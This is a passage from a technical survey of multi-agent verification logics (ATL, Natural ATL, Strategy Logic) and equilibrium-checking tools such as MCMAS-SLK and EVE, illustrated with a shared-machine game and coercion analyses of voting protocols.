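| One-step ATL, objective | P | PSPACE |
| One-step ATL, subjective | Between NP and Δ₂P | P^NEXP |
| ATL | Δ₂P | P^NEXP |
| ATL* | PSPACE | P^NEXP |
| Strategy Logic with knowledge | PSPACE | AEXP(poly) |

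P^NEXP contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it can call a solver for NEXP problems, where NEXP is the exponential-time counterpart of NP. AEXP(poly) contains the problems solvable in exponential time with a polynomial number of switches between "there is a choice" and "for every choice".

Much of the computational difficulty comes from the size of the strategies. If an agent observes n Boolean variables, even a memoryless strategy is a table with up to 2ⁿ rows. The hardness proof uses this by representing each unknown Boolean function as an agent that observes exactly that function's inputs. Finding a winning strategy is then as hard as finding the functions.

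The first two rows show that verification becomes harder when agents must know which strategy wins. Under the objective semantics, a one-step question involves a single joint action in the current state. The subjective semantics also requires the strategy to work in every state that looks the same to the agents, and the problem becomes as hard as full ATL*.

MCMAS supports ATL but not ATL* under imperfect information. This choice looks sensible when a model's states are listed explicitly, because ATL is then in a lower complexity class than ATL*, but the two logics are in the same class when the model is given as Boolean formulas. He and colleagues also correct a 2015 paper by Huang, Chen and Su, which claimed that both problems were NEXP-complete.

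### Strategies simple enough to follow

A uniform strategy may still be useless if it is too complicated for the agent to carry out. Jamroga, Malvone and Murano therefore developed Natural ATL (NatATL), which limits the complexity of strategies. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) defines a natural strategy as an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The agent follows the first rule whose condition holds, and the last condition is always "true". The complexity of a strategy is the total size of its conditions. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≤k ψ means that coalition A can enforce ψ with strategies whose complexities add up to at most k.

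If the three agents see the whole state of the shared machine, they can take turns by following these rules:

- Agent 1: if served₁ ∨ served₂, wait; otherwise, request.
- Agent 2: if served₁, request; otherwise, wait.
- Agent 3: if served₂, request; otherwise, wait.

If each symbol counts as one, including the final "true" in each list, the complexities are 4, 2 and 2, so k = 8 is enough. Two agents who protect the machine by always waiting need only k = 2.

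Natural strategies can also have memory, in which case their conditions are regular expressions over the history. Model checking for the full-information version of NatATL is in PSPACE with such strategies and Δ₂P-complete with memoryless ones. If k is fixed, the memoryless case is in P, but with a large constant, because the known upper bound on the number of candidate strategies has an exponent of k². Aruta and colleagues use a language model to propose candidates, which a conventional checker accepts or rejects.

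The limit is useful for safety when it applies to the defenders, because a guarantee that people can uphold by following a few short rules is more credible than one that needs a thousand. The result is weaker if the limit applies to attackers. A proof that no attacker with k ≤ 10 can cause harm does not cover an attacker whose software follows longer rules.

### Coercion in a voting protocol

Elections are a natural test for these methods because an election's safety depends on who can find out what. A voting system resists coercion if, whatever a coercer does, voters can vote as they wish while appearing to obey. Belardinelli and colleagues analysed a simplified version of ThreeBallot, a paper voting protocol that uses no cryptography.

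Each voter receives three ballot strips listing the same candidates. Voters mark their chosen candidate on two strips and every other candidate on one, then put all three strips into the ballot box. They take home a copy of one strip, and after the election a public board displays every strip cast. To get a candidate's total, officials count the candidate's marks and subtract the number of voters. With five voters, a candidate who has three supporters gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 marks, so the total is 8 − 5 = 3 votes.

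The main property in the study is that the attacker, who is also a voter, has no strategy for learning how another voter voted. The published formula for a successful attack contains an error. It is satisfied if the attacker can bring about a state in which "the results are out and the voter has voted" implies "the attacker knows the vote". That implication is trivially true before the results are out, so the formula makes sense only with "and" in place of "implies".

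Belardinelli and colleagues built three models for MCMAS. The first allows every order of a voter's strips and copies them to the board one by one in random order. The second sorts each voter's strips, and the third replaces the board with a running count for each candidate. With five voters and two candidates, the board has 15 places, each empty or holding one of four patterns, so there are about 30 billion conceivable boards. The third model needs only two counters that never exceed 10.

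They argue that the models are bisimilar for the attacker, meaning that each can match the other step by step in everything relevant to the attacker's abilities and the voters' choices. A verdict on the smallest model then also holds for the largest. This requires a strong enough definition of bisimilarity. The weaker one in their earlier conference paper did not preserve even ATL formulas.

The analysis could handle elections with five voters and two candidates, or three voters and four candidates. An earlier analysis by other researchers, using a different formalism, had stopped at three voters and two candidates. Anonymity is not assured when there are three or fewer voters, including the attacker.

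These elections are tiny, and the model leaves out much of what a coercer would use, including identification numbers on the strips, take-home copies, memory of past events, and the ability to give orders. A real coercer might order someone to mark the strips in an unusual pattern and then look for that pattern on the board. *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) comes closer to this threat with a model inspired by Estonian elections, in which a coercer punishes or rewards voters based on the proof they show of how, or whether, they voted.

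### When the adversary sees more than the model allows

Suppose a verifier assumes that an attacker cannot distinguish two states, but the attacker can. Every strategy that was uniform under the assumed view is still uniform, and the attacker also gains new uniform strategies. The claim ¬⟨⟨attacker⟩⟩F harm can therefore change from true to false, as it would for the vault if the robber had a camera above the keypad.

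A guarantee of the form ⟨⟨defenders⟩⟩G safe covers every action the attacker could take, whether through knowledge or luck, so it does not have this weakness. It can be invalid, however, if the real defenders see less than they do in the model.

When it is unclear what an attacker can see, a cautious verifier can assume that the attacker sees everything. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) uses this assumption to obtain an upper bound on what an agent can achieve. If an attacker who sees everything has no strategy that guarantees harm, then an attacker who sees less has none either. This check also takes less computation than one that models the attacker's limited view. But if an attacker who sees everything does have such a strategy, the result is inconclusive for one who sees less.

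This approach does not work for secrecy, where the harm is that the attacker learns something. An attacker who sees everything knows every vote, so the verifier has to specify what stays hidden and may get it wrong. This happened with Loki, an internet voting protocol that Giustolisi and colleagues proposed in 2024. Voters can vote several times, and every ballot contains an encrypted list of the positions of the voter's earlier freely cast ballots. A coerced voter supplies a false list, which tells the server to ignore the coerced ballot. The server also adds dummy ballots to hide what is going on.

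Loki relies on the coercer not knowing the voter's history. In *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion*, Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias (2026) showed, with supporting data from Estonian elections, that a coercer can often infer this history, especially early in an election. By trying likely histories, the coercer can cast a ballot that the server accepts as freely cast. In a second attack, the coercer orders someone not to vote and can detect whether that person obeyed. Loki's designers had argued for its security using their own definition of coercion resistance. Qiao and colleagues trace both weaknesses to assumptions in that definition and to the lack of a model of how people actually vote.

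They also proved that a large class of protocols, including all the well-known designs, cannot prevent coercion up to the last minute unless voters and election authorities share a secret agreed in advance. Their repaired version of Loki uses such secrets, so voters must again store and hide a credential, which Loki's designers had set out to avoid.

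## Strategy Logic: writing equilibria and deviations as formulas

In ATL*, each coalition operator lets the coalition's members choose new strategies. On the shared machine, ⟨⟨1,2,3⟩⟩X served₁ ∧ ⟨⟨1,2,3⟩⟩X served₂ is therefore true in the idle state, even though agent 1 has to request the machine to make the first half true and wait to make the second half true. ATL* has no general way to require that agent 1 use the same strategy in both halves, which the definition of a Nash equilibrium needs.

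Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman, in *Strategy Logic*, solved this problem in 2007 by introducing variables that stand for strategies. One of their examples is

∃x (∃y₁ (G p)(x, y₁) ∧ ∃y₂ (G q)(x, y₂)).

It means that player 1 has a single strategy x that keeps p true forever if player 2 plays y₁, and keeps q true forever if player 2 plays y₂. No ATL* formula is equivalent to it.

Their logic covers two players who take turns, a setting where ATL* can express equilibria after all, although the ATL* formula may be doubly exponentially longer. For instance, an equilibrium in which both players miss their goals exists exactly when ⟨⟨1⟩⟩¬γ₂ ∧ ⟨⟨2⟩⟩¬γ₁ is true, since each player then has a strategy to keep the other from reaching its goal. *Reasoning About Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2011) extended the logic to any number of agents who choose at the same time, and Strategy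 Logic (SL) now usually means this version.

### Choosing a strategy and assigning it to an agent

SL adds three constructions to LTL:

- ∃x φ: there is a strategy x for which φ is true.
- ∀x φ: φ is true for every strategy x.
- (a, x) φ: φ is true when agent a follows strategy x. This is called a binding.

The exact definition uses an assignment χ, a table that lists a strategy for each variable and agent that has been assigned one. The formula ∃x φ is true under χ if some strategy σ makes φ true under χ[x ↦ σ], which is the same table with σ entered for x. The formula (a, x) φ is true under χ if φ is true under χ[a ↦ χ(x)], which copies the strategy in row x into row a. Once every agent has a strategy, the table determines a single run, and the LTL operators have their usual meaning on that run.

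The ATL formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ¬broken becomes

∃x ∃y ∀z (1,x)(2,y)(3,z) G ¬broken.

Because SL separates choosing a strategy from assigning it to an agent, a formula can express a deviation by giving one agent a new strategy and leaving the others in place. A formula can also assign the same strategy variable to several agents. On the shared machine, ∃x (1,x)(2,x)(3,x) F served₁ is false, because three agents that run the same deterministic strategy see the same history and take the same action. They cannot take turns, so they either all wait or break the machine, and agent 1 is never served.

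### Four formulas for the shared machine

Let β stand for (1,x₁)(2,x₂)(3,x₃), which gives each agent its own strategy. Then β γ₁ means that the machine serves agent 1 infinitely often under this profile, and β (1,y) γ₁ means that it still does so if agent 1 alone switches to y. Agent 1 has no reason to deviate if (∃y β (1,y) γ₁) → β γ₁. Requiring this of all three agents gives the condition for a Nash equilibrium:

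NE = ⋀ᵢ ((∃y β (i,y) γᵢ) → β γᵢ).

The claim that a Nash equilibrium exists is then

∃x₁ ∃x₂ ∃x₃ NE.

It is true for the shared machine, since agents who take turns all reach their goals. The claim that every Nash equilibrium is safe is

∀x₁ ∀x₂ ∀x₃ (NE → β G ¬broken).

This one is false. If all three agents request the machine in every round, it breaks immediately, and no agent could have prevented that by changing its own strategy.

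The first claim rules out the vacuous case, a game without equilibria. Mogavero and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors played until somebody wins. For any pair of deterministic strategies, at least one player does not win and could have won by switching strategies.

The third formula gives a single agent a strategy that is safe against everything the others might do:

∃x ∀y ∀z (1,x)(2,y)(3,z) G ¬broken.

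It is equivalent to the ATL formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G ¬broken, which is false for the shared machine. The fourth formula describes a profile that stays safe when any one agent switches to an arbitrary strategy:

∃x₁ ∃x₂ ∃x₃ ∀y (β (1,y) G ¬broken ∧ β (2,y) G ¬broken ∧ β (3,y) G ¬broken).

The agents' goals do not appear in this formula, so y can represent malice or a malfunction. The formula is true because all three agents can always wait, and a single deviator then has nobody to collide with. This does not show whether a profile that serves every agent can have the same property. The formula also requires more than the three ATL statements that each pair of agents can keep the machine safe. Under those statements, agent 1 could use one strategy when paired with agent 2 and another when paired with agent 3, but here it needs a single strategy that works whichever other agent deviates.

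SL can also describe harm that costs the deviator nothing. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma from Mogavero and colleagues, two accomplices each want to stay out of jail forever. If both always stay silent, both remain free, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But either could testify, remain free and send the other to jail. To exclude such profiles, they add a condition for every pair of different agents i and j:

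β γⱼ → ∀y ((β γᵢ ↔ β (i,y) γᵢ) → β (i,y) γⱼ).

If agent j reaches its goal, it must still do so after any deviation by agent i that leaves agent i's own result unchanged. Taking turns in fixed rounds on the shared machine meets this condition, because an agent can take away another agent's turns only by breaking the machine, and it would then lose its own turns too. An agent willing to accept that loss could still break the machine.

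### When a strategy depends on the opponent's plans

The order of the quantifiers determines which strategies can depend on which. In matching pennies, where player 1 wants the coins to match and p means that they do, ∃x ∀y (1,x)(2,y) X p is false. Reversing the quantifiers makes the formula true, because x can then depend on y and copy it. In a safety claim, putting the defence first means that a single defence works against every attack, while putting the attack first means only that each attack has a defence, which the defender must know the attack in advance to choose.

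Sometimes knowing the opponent's next move is not enough. Mogavero and colleagues use an example in a proof that amounts to an agent turning a lamp on or off in each round. Under the definition above, it is true that for every strategy x there is a strategy y that does the opposite of x in round 1 and the same as x in round 2. But if x turns the lamp on in round 1, y turns it off, and in round 2 y has to do what x would do after the lamp had been on. That history never occurs when the agent follows y, so the agent can't learn the right action by watching the lamp.

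The remedy is to restrict what a strategy can depend on. Under a behavioural (or elementary) reading, the action that an existentially quantified strategy takes after a history h can depend on the universally quantified strategies earlier in the formula only through what they do at h and at earlier points of the same history. It cannot depend on their later choices or on their choices in histories that did not occur. The lamp claim is false under this reading.

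The matching pennies formula is still true with the quantifiers reversed, because x may depend on y's move at the same moment. A formula for a defence that works under simultaneous choice must therefore still put the defender's quantifier first.

The equilibrium formulas need the original, unrestricted reading. Showing that an unsafe profile is not an equilibrium requires finding a profitable deviation, which, under the definition of a Nash equilibrium, may depend on everything the other agents plan to do. The third and fourth formulas work under either reading because their existential quantifiers all come first.

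Gardy, Bouyer and Markey (2017), in *Dependences in Strategy Logic*, propose a looser restriction called timeline dependence. It also lets a strategy react to earlier moves by strategies that come later in the formula, which is reasonable because those moves have already happened. They show that under restricted readings, a formula and its negation can both fail, since each may require a strategy that nobody could carry out. A failed safety formula therefore does not prove that a workable attack exists. For one large fragment, they prove that a formula and its negation cannot both fail under timeline dependence, and that model checking is 2EXPTIME-complete.

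### What full Strategy Logic costs

Model checking for full SL is decidable but non-elementary, so no fixed tower of exponentials (2^n, 2^(2^n) and so on) bounds the running time for all formulas. Each switch between ∃ and ∀ can add another exponential. In *A Look Back at Strategy Logic*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman (2026) trace this to the usual algorithm, which represents sets of strategies by automata that read infinite trees. At each switch, the algorithm must complement the automaton, and the result can be exponentially larger.

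Mogavero and colleagues proved that this complexity is unavoidable, even for a model with one agent and two states. An earlier paper on the logic had presented a doubly exponential algorithm, but it turned out to work only for a fragment of the logic. The running time is polynomial in the number of states, so the size of the model matters much less than the formula.

The formulas above are easier to check than this worst case because each switches quantifiers only once. *Extended Graded Modalities in Strategy Logic* (Aminof, Malvone and colleagues, 2016) puts the test for a Nash equilibrium in 2EXPTIME, the same class as model checking ATL*. The claim that every equilibrium is safe has the same bound, since it is false exactly when some equilibrium is unsafe.

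The one-goal fragment of Strategy Logic, SL[1G], keeps this bound however often the quantifiers alternate. Its formulas must follow each block of quantifiers with one binding of all the agents and one temporal goal. The behavioural and unrestricted readings are equivalent in this fragment, so a model checker can work with one action at a time instead of whole strategies.

SL[1G] can express everything in ATL* and more. For example, the formula ∀x ∃y ∀z (1,x)(2,y)(3,z) X p means that agent 2 can make p true in the next step if it knows agent 1's choice but not agent 3's. Mogavero and colleagues prove that ATL* has no equivalent formula.

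Only the third formula for the shared machine belongs to SL[1G]. The others compare several runs that share strategies, so they do not have the required form. Aminof and colleagues report a common belief, not a proof, that SL[1G] cannot express Nash equilibria at all. Model checking stays in 2EXPTIME if several goals are joined only by "and", as in the fourth formula, but becomes non-elementary again if they can be combined arbitrarily with "and", "or" and "not".

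Both versions of SL use deterministic strategies. Chatterjee and colleagues consider this a poor fit for games with simultaneous choices, where players may need to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors, so they limited their original logic to turn-based games. But with randomised strategies and simultaneous choices, even the existence of an equilibrium is undecidable.

### Testing whether an equilibrium is unique

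If a game has several equilibria, knowing that the agents are rational does not reveal which one they will play. Graded Strategy Logic, which Aminof and colleagues developed, can test for this problem. It replaces "there is a strategy" with "there are at least g different tuples of strategies", written ∃^≥g. A game has exactly one Nash equilibrium if

∃^≥1(x₁,x₂,x₃) NE ∧ ¬∃^≥2(x₁,x₂,x₃) NE.

This test and the corresponding test for subgame-perfect equilibria are both in 2EXPTIME, so testing uniqueness is no harder in this sense than testing existence.

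The test is very strict, though, because it counts two strategies as different if they disagree after any history, even one that never occurs. Once the shared machine is broken, an agent's actions have no effect, so changing one of them turns any equilibrium into a second equilibrium with the same run. The test therefore fails for a reason unrelated to safety. Another approach counts strategies as different only if they differ in effect, but its model-checking problem has a solution only for a weak fragment that, as far as Aminof and colleagues know, cannot express Nash equilibria. Checking that all equilibria are safe, however many there are, is usually more useful for verifying safety.

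### MCMAS-SLK and later tools

MCMAS-SLK (Čermák, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2014) was the first model checker for formulas like these. The user writes a file that lists each agent's variables and actions, when each action is available, and how its variables change. The formula can combine SL with statements about what agents know. If the formula is false, the tool returns strategies for the universally quantified variables as a counterexample.

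The tool considers only memoryless strategies. For each subformula, its algorithm computes the set of pairs ⟨g, χ⟩ that make the subformula true, where g is a state and χ assigns strategies to variables. It stores these sets as binary decision diagrams.

One experiment used the dining cryptographers protocol, which lets a group find out whether one of its members paid for dinner without revealing who. With 17 cryptographers, the model had 9.44 million reachable states, and checking an SL formula took 768 seconds. Checking the same requirement written without strategy quantifiers took 0.13 seconds, not counting about ten seconds to find the reachable states.

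Checking equilibria was much harder. In a cake-cutting problem, Čermák and colleagues looked for a way to divide a cake so that at least one Nash equilibrium exists and every equilibrium gives each agent a fair share. The tool found a solution for two agents and a cake of size two. With a cake of size three, the model had only 29 reachable states, but the encoding needed 105 Boolean variables, most of them for strategies. The decision diagrams grew to about a billion nodes, and the check failed.

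Later work has mostly made progress by restricting the logic. Čermák, Lomuscio and Murano developed the method behind MCMAS-SL[1G] in *Verifying and Synthesising Multi-Agent Systems against One-Goal Strategy Logic Specifications*. It handles agents with perfect recall but only one goal at a time. In 2025, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli built an ATL* checker that is faster on all but the smallest version of the benchmark with competing processes, but it can check only the third of the four formulas for the shared machine.

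Two projects still aim to support the full logic. *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (2023) replaces the model with a coarser one, in which a formula can be true, false or undetermined. It analyses a scheduler and presents the method as a first step towards practical use. *VITAMIN* (2024) is a modular framework that selects a verification method to suit the model and the logic, and its design includes SL.

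Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli still list MCMAS-SLK as the existing tool for full SL, and Imperial College London's *Extensions for MCMAS* labels it experimental. The two researchers' list concerns strategies with perfect recall, which MCMAS-SLK does not support, so none of the listed tools can check the Nash formula for agents that remember what the others did. Algorithms designed specifically for equilibria are used for that instead.

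## Equilibrium checking: is the system safe when every agent pursues its own goal?

Most algorithms designed for equilibria come from rational verification, a line of research that Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues (2016) set out in *Rational Verification: From Model Checking to Equilibrium Checking*. They argue that when agents work for different owners, there is no single specification for the whole system. Each agent's specification is its own goal, and the agent is correct if it pursues that goal rationally. Their main example is sniping on eBay, which we can predict only if we know that bidders want to win.

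An equilibrium checker therefore needs a goal γᵢ for each agent i, in addition to the model and the temporal formula φ that an ordinary model checker takes.

### Four questions about equilibria

Let NE be the set of Nash equilibria of a system. Research on rational verification deals mainly with four problems:

| Problem | Question |
|---|---|
| Is-NE | Does a given profile σ belong to NE? |
| Non-emptiness | Does NE contain any profile? |
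| E-Nash | Does ρ(σ) satisfy φ for some σ in NE? |
| A-Nash | Does ρ(σ) satisfy φ for every σ in NE? |

Strategy Logic can express the last three problems, but an algorithm designed only for them can avoid much of the computation that the full logic requires.

Wooldridge and colleagues use two computers that share files as an example. In each round, a computer either uploads or tries to download, and a download succeeds only if the other computer is uploading. Each wants to download successfully infinitely often. If both always try to download, neither ever succeeds, yet this is an equilibrium because neither can download from a partner that never uploads. If both instead upload in odd rounds and try to download in even rounds, neither succeeds either, but this is not an equilibrium because a computer that switched to downloading in odd rounds would succeed in each of them. EAGLE, an early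 tool for Is-NE, can confirm both results.

The game also has equilibria in which both computers succeed, and others in which only one does. If one computer always downloads and the other always uploads, the downloader achieves its goal and the uploader cannot improve its own result. Wooldridge and colleagues write that every equilibrium has either no winners or two, which leaves out this case.

A safety claim about rational agents needs A-Nash, because a positive answer to E-Nash shows only that some equilibrium is safe, and the agents could settle on an unsafe one. A-Nash for φ is true exactly when E-Nash for ¬φ is false, so a checker can search for an unsafe equilibrium and, if it finds one, return the agents' strategies as a counterexample. The system must also pass the non-emptiness test, because A-Nash is trivially true when there are no equilibria.

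E-Nash is more useful to a designer who can recommend strategies to the agents, because a positive answer comes with a safe strategy profile from which no agent gains by deviating alone.

### How EVE searches for an equilibrium

The Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE) solves non-emptiness, E-Nash and A-Nash for agents with LTL goals and perfect recall. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) explains its algorithm. An agent that achieves its goal has no reason to deviate, so the algorithm considers deterrents only for the agents that fail.

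The deterrent is punishment by everyone else. The punishment region of agent j, written Punⱼ, is the set of states from which the other agents have a joint strategy that prevents γⱼ whatever agent j does. EVE uses these regions as follows:

1. Convert each agent's goal into an automaton that reads the run, and combine the automata with the model. Every state of the combined game has one number per agent, and an agent achieves its goal if the smallest of its numbers that occurs infinitely often is even.
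2. Guess the set W of agents that achieve their goals. The remaining agents are the losers.
3. Compute Punⱼ for each loser j by solving a two-player parity game. In each round, one player chooses actions for all agents except j, and then j replies.
4. Delete every state that lies outside the punishment region of some loser. Also delete every joint action that a loser j could turn into a move out of Punⱼ by changing only its own action.
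5. Search the remaining graph for a run on which every agent in W achieves its goal. For E-Nash, the run must also satisfy φ.
6. If there is no such run, go back to step 2 and try another W. If every W fails, no equilibrium of the required kind exists.

A run that survives this procedure comes from an equilibrium in which all agents follow the run until some loser j departs from it, and then the others punish j forever. Since the departure can lead only to states in Punⱼ, agent j gains nothing. Conversely, if a loser could step outside its punishment region at some point on a run, that run cannot come from an equilibrium. The loser would deviate there because, whatever strategies the other agents have fixed, it has a reply that achieves its goal.

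Agents may have to sacrifice their own goals to punish a deviation, so the threat may not be credible. The argument also assumes that the deviating agent can choose its reply as if it knew the others' exact strategies in advance.

The running time is polynomial in the number of states of the original model, exponential in the number of agents (because there are 2ⁿ possible sets W), and doubly exponential in the length of the goals.

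### What EVE's method shows about the shared machine

Agent i wants the shared machine to serve it infinitely often. The first step adds no new states here, because it is enough to give agent i the number 0 in serveᵢ and 1 in the other four states.

Every agent's punishment region contains all five states. A single opponent can deny agent 1 service by requesting the machine in every round, since any request by agent 1 then causes a collision. Step 4 therefore deletes nothing, whichever agents are in W, and every possible run is an equilibrium run. These runs include taking turns, leaving the machine idle forever, and breaking it in round 1. In each case, every agent's strategy is to follow the planned run and, if the states ever differ from the plan, to request the machine in every round from then on.

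E-Nash is thus true for G ¬broken, and A-Nash is false. Assuming that agents pursue their goals rules out no runs here, so A-Nash gives the same result as ordinary model checking for every formula.

The simplest unsafe equilibrium is still the one in which all three agents always request. Requiring subgame-perfect equilibrium does not remove it, because after any history the other two agents are about to collide, so no agent can save the machine by acting differently.

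Under these goals, even an agent that wants to use the machine has no reason to keep it intact once the machine stops serving that agent, because the agent is equally badly off whether the machine is intact or broken. Suppose instead that each agent ranks service infinitely often first, an intact machine without such service second, and a broken machine last.

With only two agents, every equilibrium is now safe. A profile that leads to a collision is not an equilibrium, because either agent would do better by waiting in every round. A collision needs two requests, so the machine would stay intact, which both agents prefer. Taking turns is still an equilibrium, so the result is not vacuous.

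With three agents, every run is still an equilibrium run under the new preferences, because any two agents can punish the third by breaking the machine, which is now the third agent's worst outcome. For example, if all three always request and one switches to waiting, the other two still collide.

The difference comes from what one agent can guarantee alone. If some agent prefers every safe run to every unsafe one and can enforce safety by itself, then every Nash equilibrium is safe, because that agent would switch to its safe strategy if the outcome were unsafe. An agent that prefers safe runs but cannot enforce safety alone gives no such guarantee. In ATL, the ability of agent i to enforce safety alone is written ⟨⟨i⟩⟩G ¬broken, which is true on a machine with two agents and false on one with three.

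### Complexity by type of goal

Non-emptiness, E-Nash and A-Nash are 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL goals, while Is-NE is PSPACE-complete, the same as ordinary LTL model checking. Checking whether a given profile is an equilibrium is therefore much easier than searching through all possible profiles.

The high complexity comes from the synthesis problem that Pnueli and Rosner studied. Suppose two agents have the goals φ and ¬φ. In an equilibrium where φ holds, the second agent fails and could not succeed by changing its strategy, so the first agent's strategy guarantees φ whatever the second agent does. E-Nash for φ therefore decides whether the first agent has a winning strategy. Abate and colleagues present this argument with A-Nash instead, but that version fails in games such as matching pennies. Neither player can force a win in that game, but A-Nash is vacuously true because there is no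 equilibrium in deterministic strategies.

Equilibrium checking takes considerably less computation when the agents' goals are simpler. The table combines a result for safety goals that Abate and colleagues report with results from *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022). GR(1) formulas are the implications between "infinitely often" conditions that Bloem and colleagues used for synthesis. An agent with a mean-payoff goal receives a number in every state and tries to maximize the long-run average.

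| Agents' goals | Property φ | Complexity of E-Nash |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Safety, of the form G p | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial time for a fixed number of agents |
| Mean payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Mean payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

The safety result applies to games in which each agent sets its own Boolean variables in every round and p contains no temporal operators. The GR(1) and mean-payoff results assume a model that lists every state, so much of the computation they save can be needed again when the model is described compactly.

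The cases that take the least computation can still be used to check safety, even though GR(1) can express only what happens infinitely often. A GR(1) formula cannot directly describe a single collision between two robots that then drive on, but a modeller can add a variable that becomes true at the first violation and stays true. A violation then occurs exactly when the variable is true infinitely often, which GR(1) can express. Adding the variable at most doubles the number of states. The shared machine's broken state already serves as such a record. Since its agents' goals are also GR(1) formulas, the machine falls under the polynomial-time case when the number of agents is fixed.

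### EVE's measured performance

Gutierrez and colleagues compared EVE with two other tools on a desktop with 8 GB of memory. PRALINE computes Nash equilibria but does not accept LTL goals, and MCMAS checks Strategy Logic formulas for agents with memoryless strategies. In one test model, a gossip protocol, servers alternate between answering clients and exchanging updates. In the other, agents vote on who may write to a shared data item. The table gives running times in seconds, with a limit of two hours.

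| Model | States | EVE, non-emptiness | PRALINE, non-emptiness | MCMAS, non-emptiness | EVE, A-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip, 4 agents | 16 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 761 | 1.41 |
| Gossip, 6 agents | 64 | 17 | 255 | Over limit | 336 |
| Gossip, 8 agents | 256 | 4,697 | Over limit | Over limit | Over limit |
| Voting, 4 agents | 5 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 1.99 | 0.68 |
| Voting, 6 agents | 7 | 5.87 | 94 | Over limit | 16 |
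| Voting, 8 agents | 9 | 167 | Over limit | Over limit | 747 |

Non-emptiness gives the fairest comparison, because the other two tools do not support E-Nash or A-Nash directly. To test E-Nash with them, Gutierrez and colleagues added two agents, one controlling a new bit p and the other a new bit q. One has the goal φ ∨ (p ↔ q) and the other φ ∨ ¬(p ↔ q). If φ is true, both agents achieve their goals. If φ is false, they are playing matching pennies, and one of them can always gain by changing its bit. The larger game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the original has one that satisfies φ. With this encoding, the other tools have to solve a game with two more agents than EVE does.

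EVE is clearly faster on the larger models, but even those models are tiny. The ATL* checker of Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli handled more than three million states on a finite-run benchmark, while EVE could not finish A-Nash for seven gossiping servers with 128 states. EVE spends most of its time translating the goals and the model description into a parity game, and finding an equilibrium is then fairly quick.

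The result also depends on what the agents can observe and remember. In EVE, agents' strategies can depend on other agents' actions as well as on states, so the agents can tell who deviated and whom to punish. In one three-agent game, EVE found an equilibrium, but PRALINE and MCMAS, whose strategies depend only on states, found none. In another game, MCMAS found equilibria in versions with six and nine states but missed them in a version with twelve, because its agents have no memory. Missing equilibria is dangerous in safety work because a checker that finds none will report that every equilibrium is safe.

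In another experiment, which concerned safety directly, two robots start at opposite corners of a grid with obstacles, and each must reach the other's starting corner. Both must move in every round, so a robot can let the other pass only by going back and forth between two free squares. Some layouts give both robots room to do this, but others do not, and in one four-by-four example there is no equilibrium in which both arrive without a crash. On seven-by-seven grids, EVE took an average of 49 seconds to determine whether a collision-free equilibrium existed.

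This is an E-Nash question, so a positive answer gives the designer a safe plan but does not guarantee that the robots will follow it. Because the robots' goals don't include avoiding collisions, any run on which both reach their corners is an equilibrium, even if they collide on the way.

### Removing bad equilibria with subsidies and fines

If a system has unsafe equilibria, its designer may be able to change the agents' incentives. *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2019) studies a designer who can pay subsidies to agents with mean-payoff goals. Under a subsidy scheme κ, agent i receives a whole number κᵢ(s) on top of its ordinary payoff whenever the system is in state s. The sum of all these numbers must not exceed a budget β.

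This budget limits payment rates, not the total paid, because it counts each agent-state pair once, however often the system visits the state.

In the weak version, the task is to find a scheme under which some equilibrium satisfies φ. In the strong version, at least one equilibrium must exist and all of them must satisfy φ, so it corresponds to a safety claim. An algorithm can solve either version by guessing a scheme and then checking the equilibria much as EVE does. Punishing an agent now means holding it to the lowest average payoff that the others can force on it.

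| Property φ | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP, suits the strong version because a single scheme has to work for every equilibrium. For GR(1) properties, a binary search over budgets finds the cheapest scheme by calling a solver for the weak or strong version polynomially many times.

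The number of possible schemes grows quickly. The shared machine has 15 agent-state pairs, so a budget of 10 allows about 3.3 million schemes.

No payment scheme that depends only on states can make the three-agent machine safe, however large the budget. If all three agents always request and one of them changes strategy, the other two still collide in round 1, so the sequence of states stays the same. The payments therefore stay the same too, and no agent gains by changing alone. To remove this equilibrium, the designer has to reward or penalise actions.

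*Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (2023) provides a suitable model, in which taxes depend on both the state and the agents' joint action. A finite-state machine can vary these taxes from round to round. Agents care first about achieving their goals, and prefer lower costs only when choosing between outcomes that satisfy their goals equally.

Suppose rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on belong to agent 1, rounds 2, 5, 8 and so on to agent 2, and the remaining rounds to agent 3. An agent that requests the machine in another agent's round pays a fine of one unit, and each agent wants to keep its total fines low. Every equilibrium is then safe. In a collision, at least two agents request in the same round, so at least one is out of turn. That agent pays a fine and fails to achieve its goal, because the machine is broken. It would do better by always waiting, which incurs no fines. Taking turns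 in the assigned rounds is an equilibrium, since all agents achieve their goals and pay no fines.

Whether a fine deters agents depends on how they add up costs. If they care about the long-run average, as with mean-payoff goals, a single fine averages out to zero over an infinite run and has no deterrent effect. The designer can fix this by fining an offender in every later round as well.

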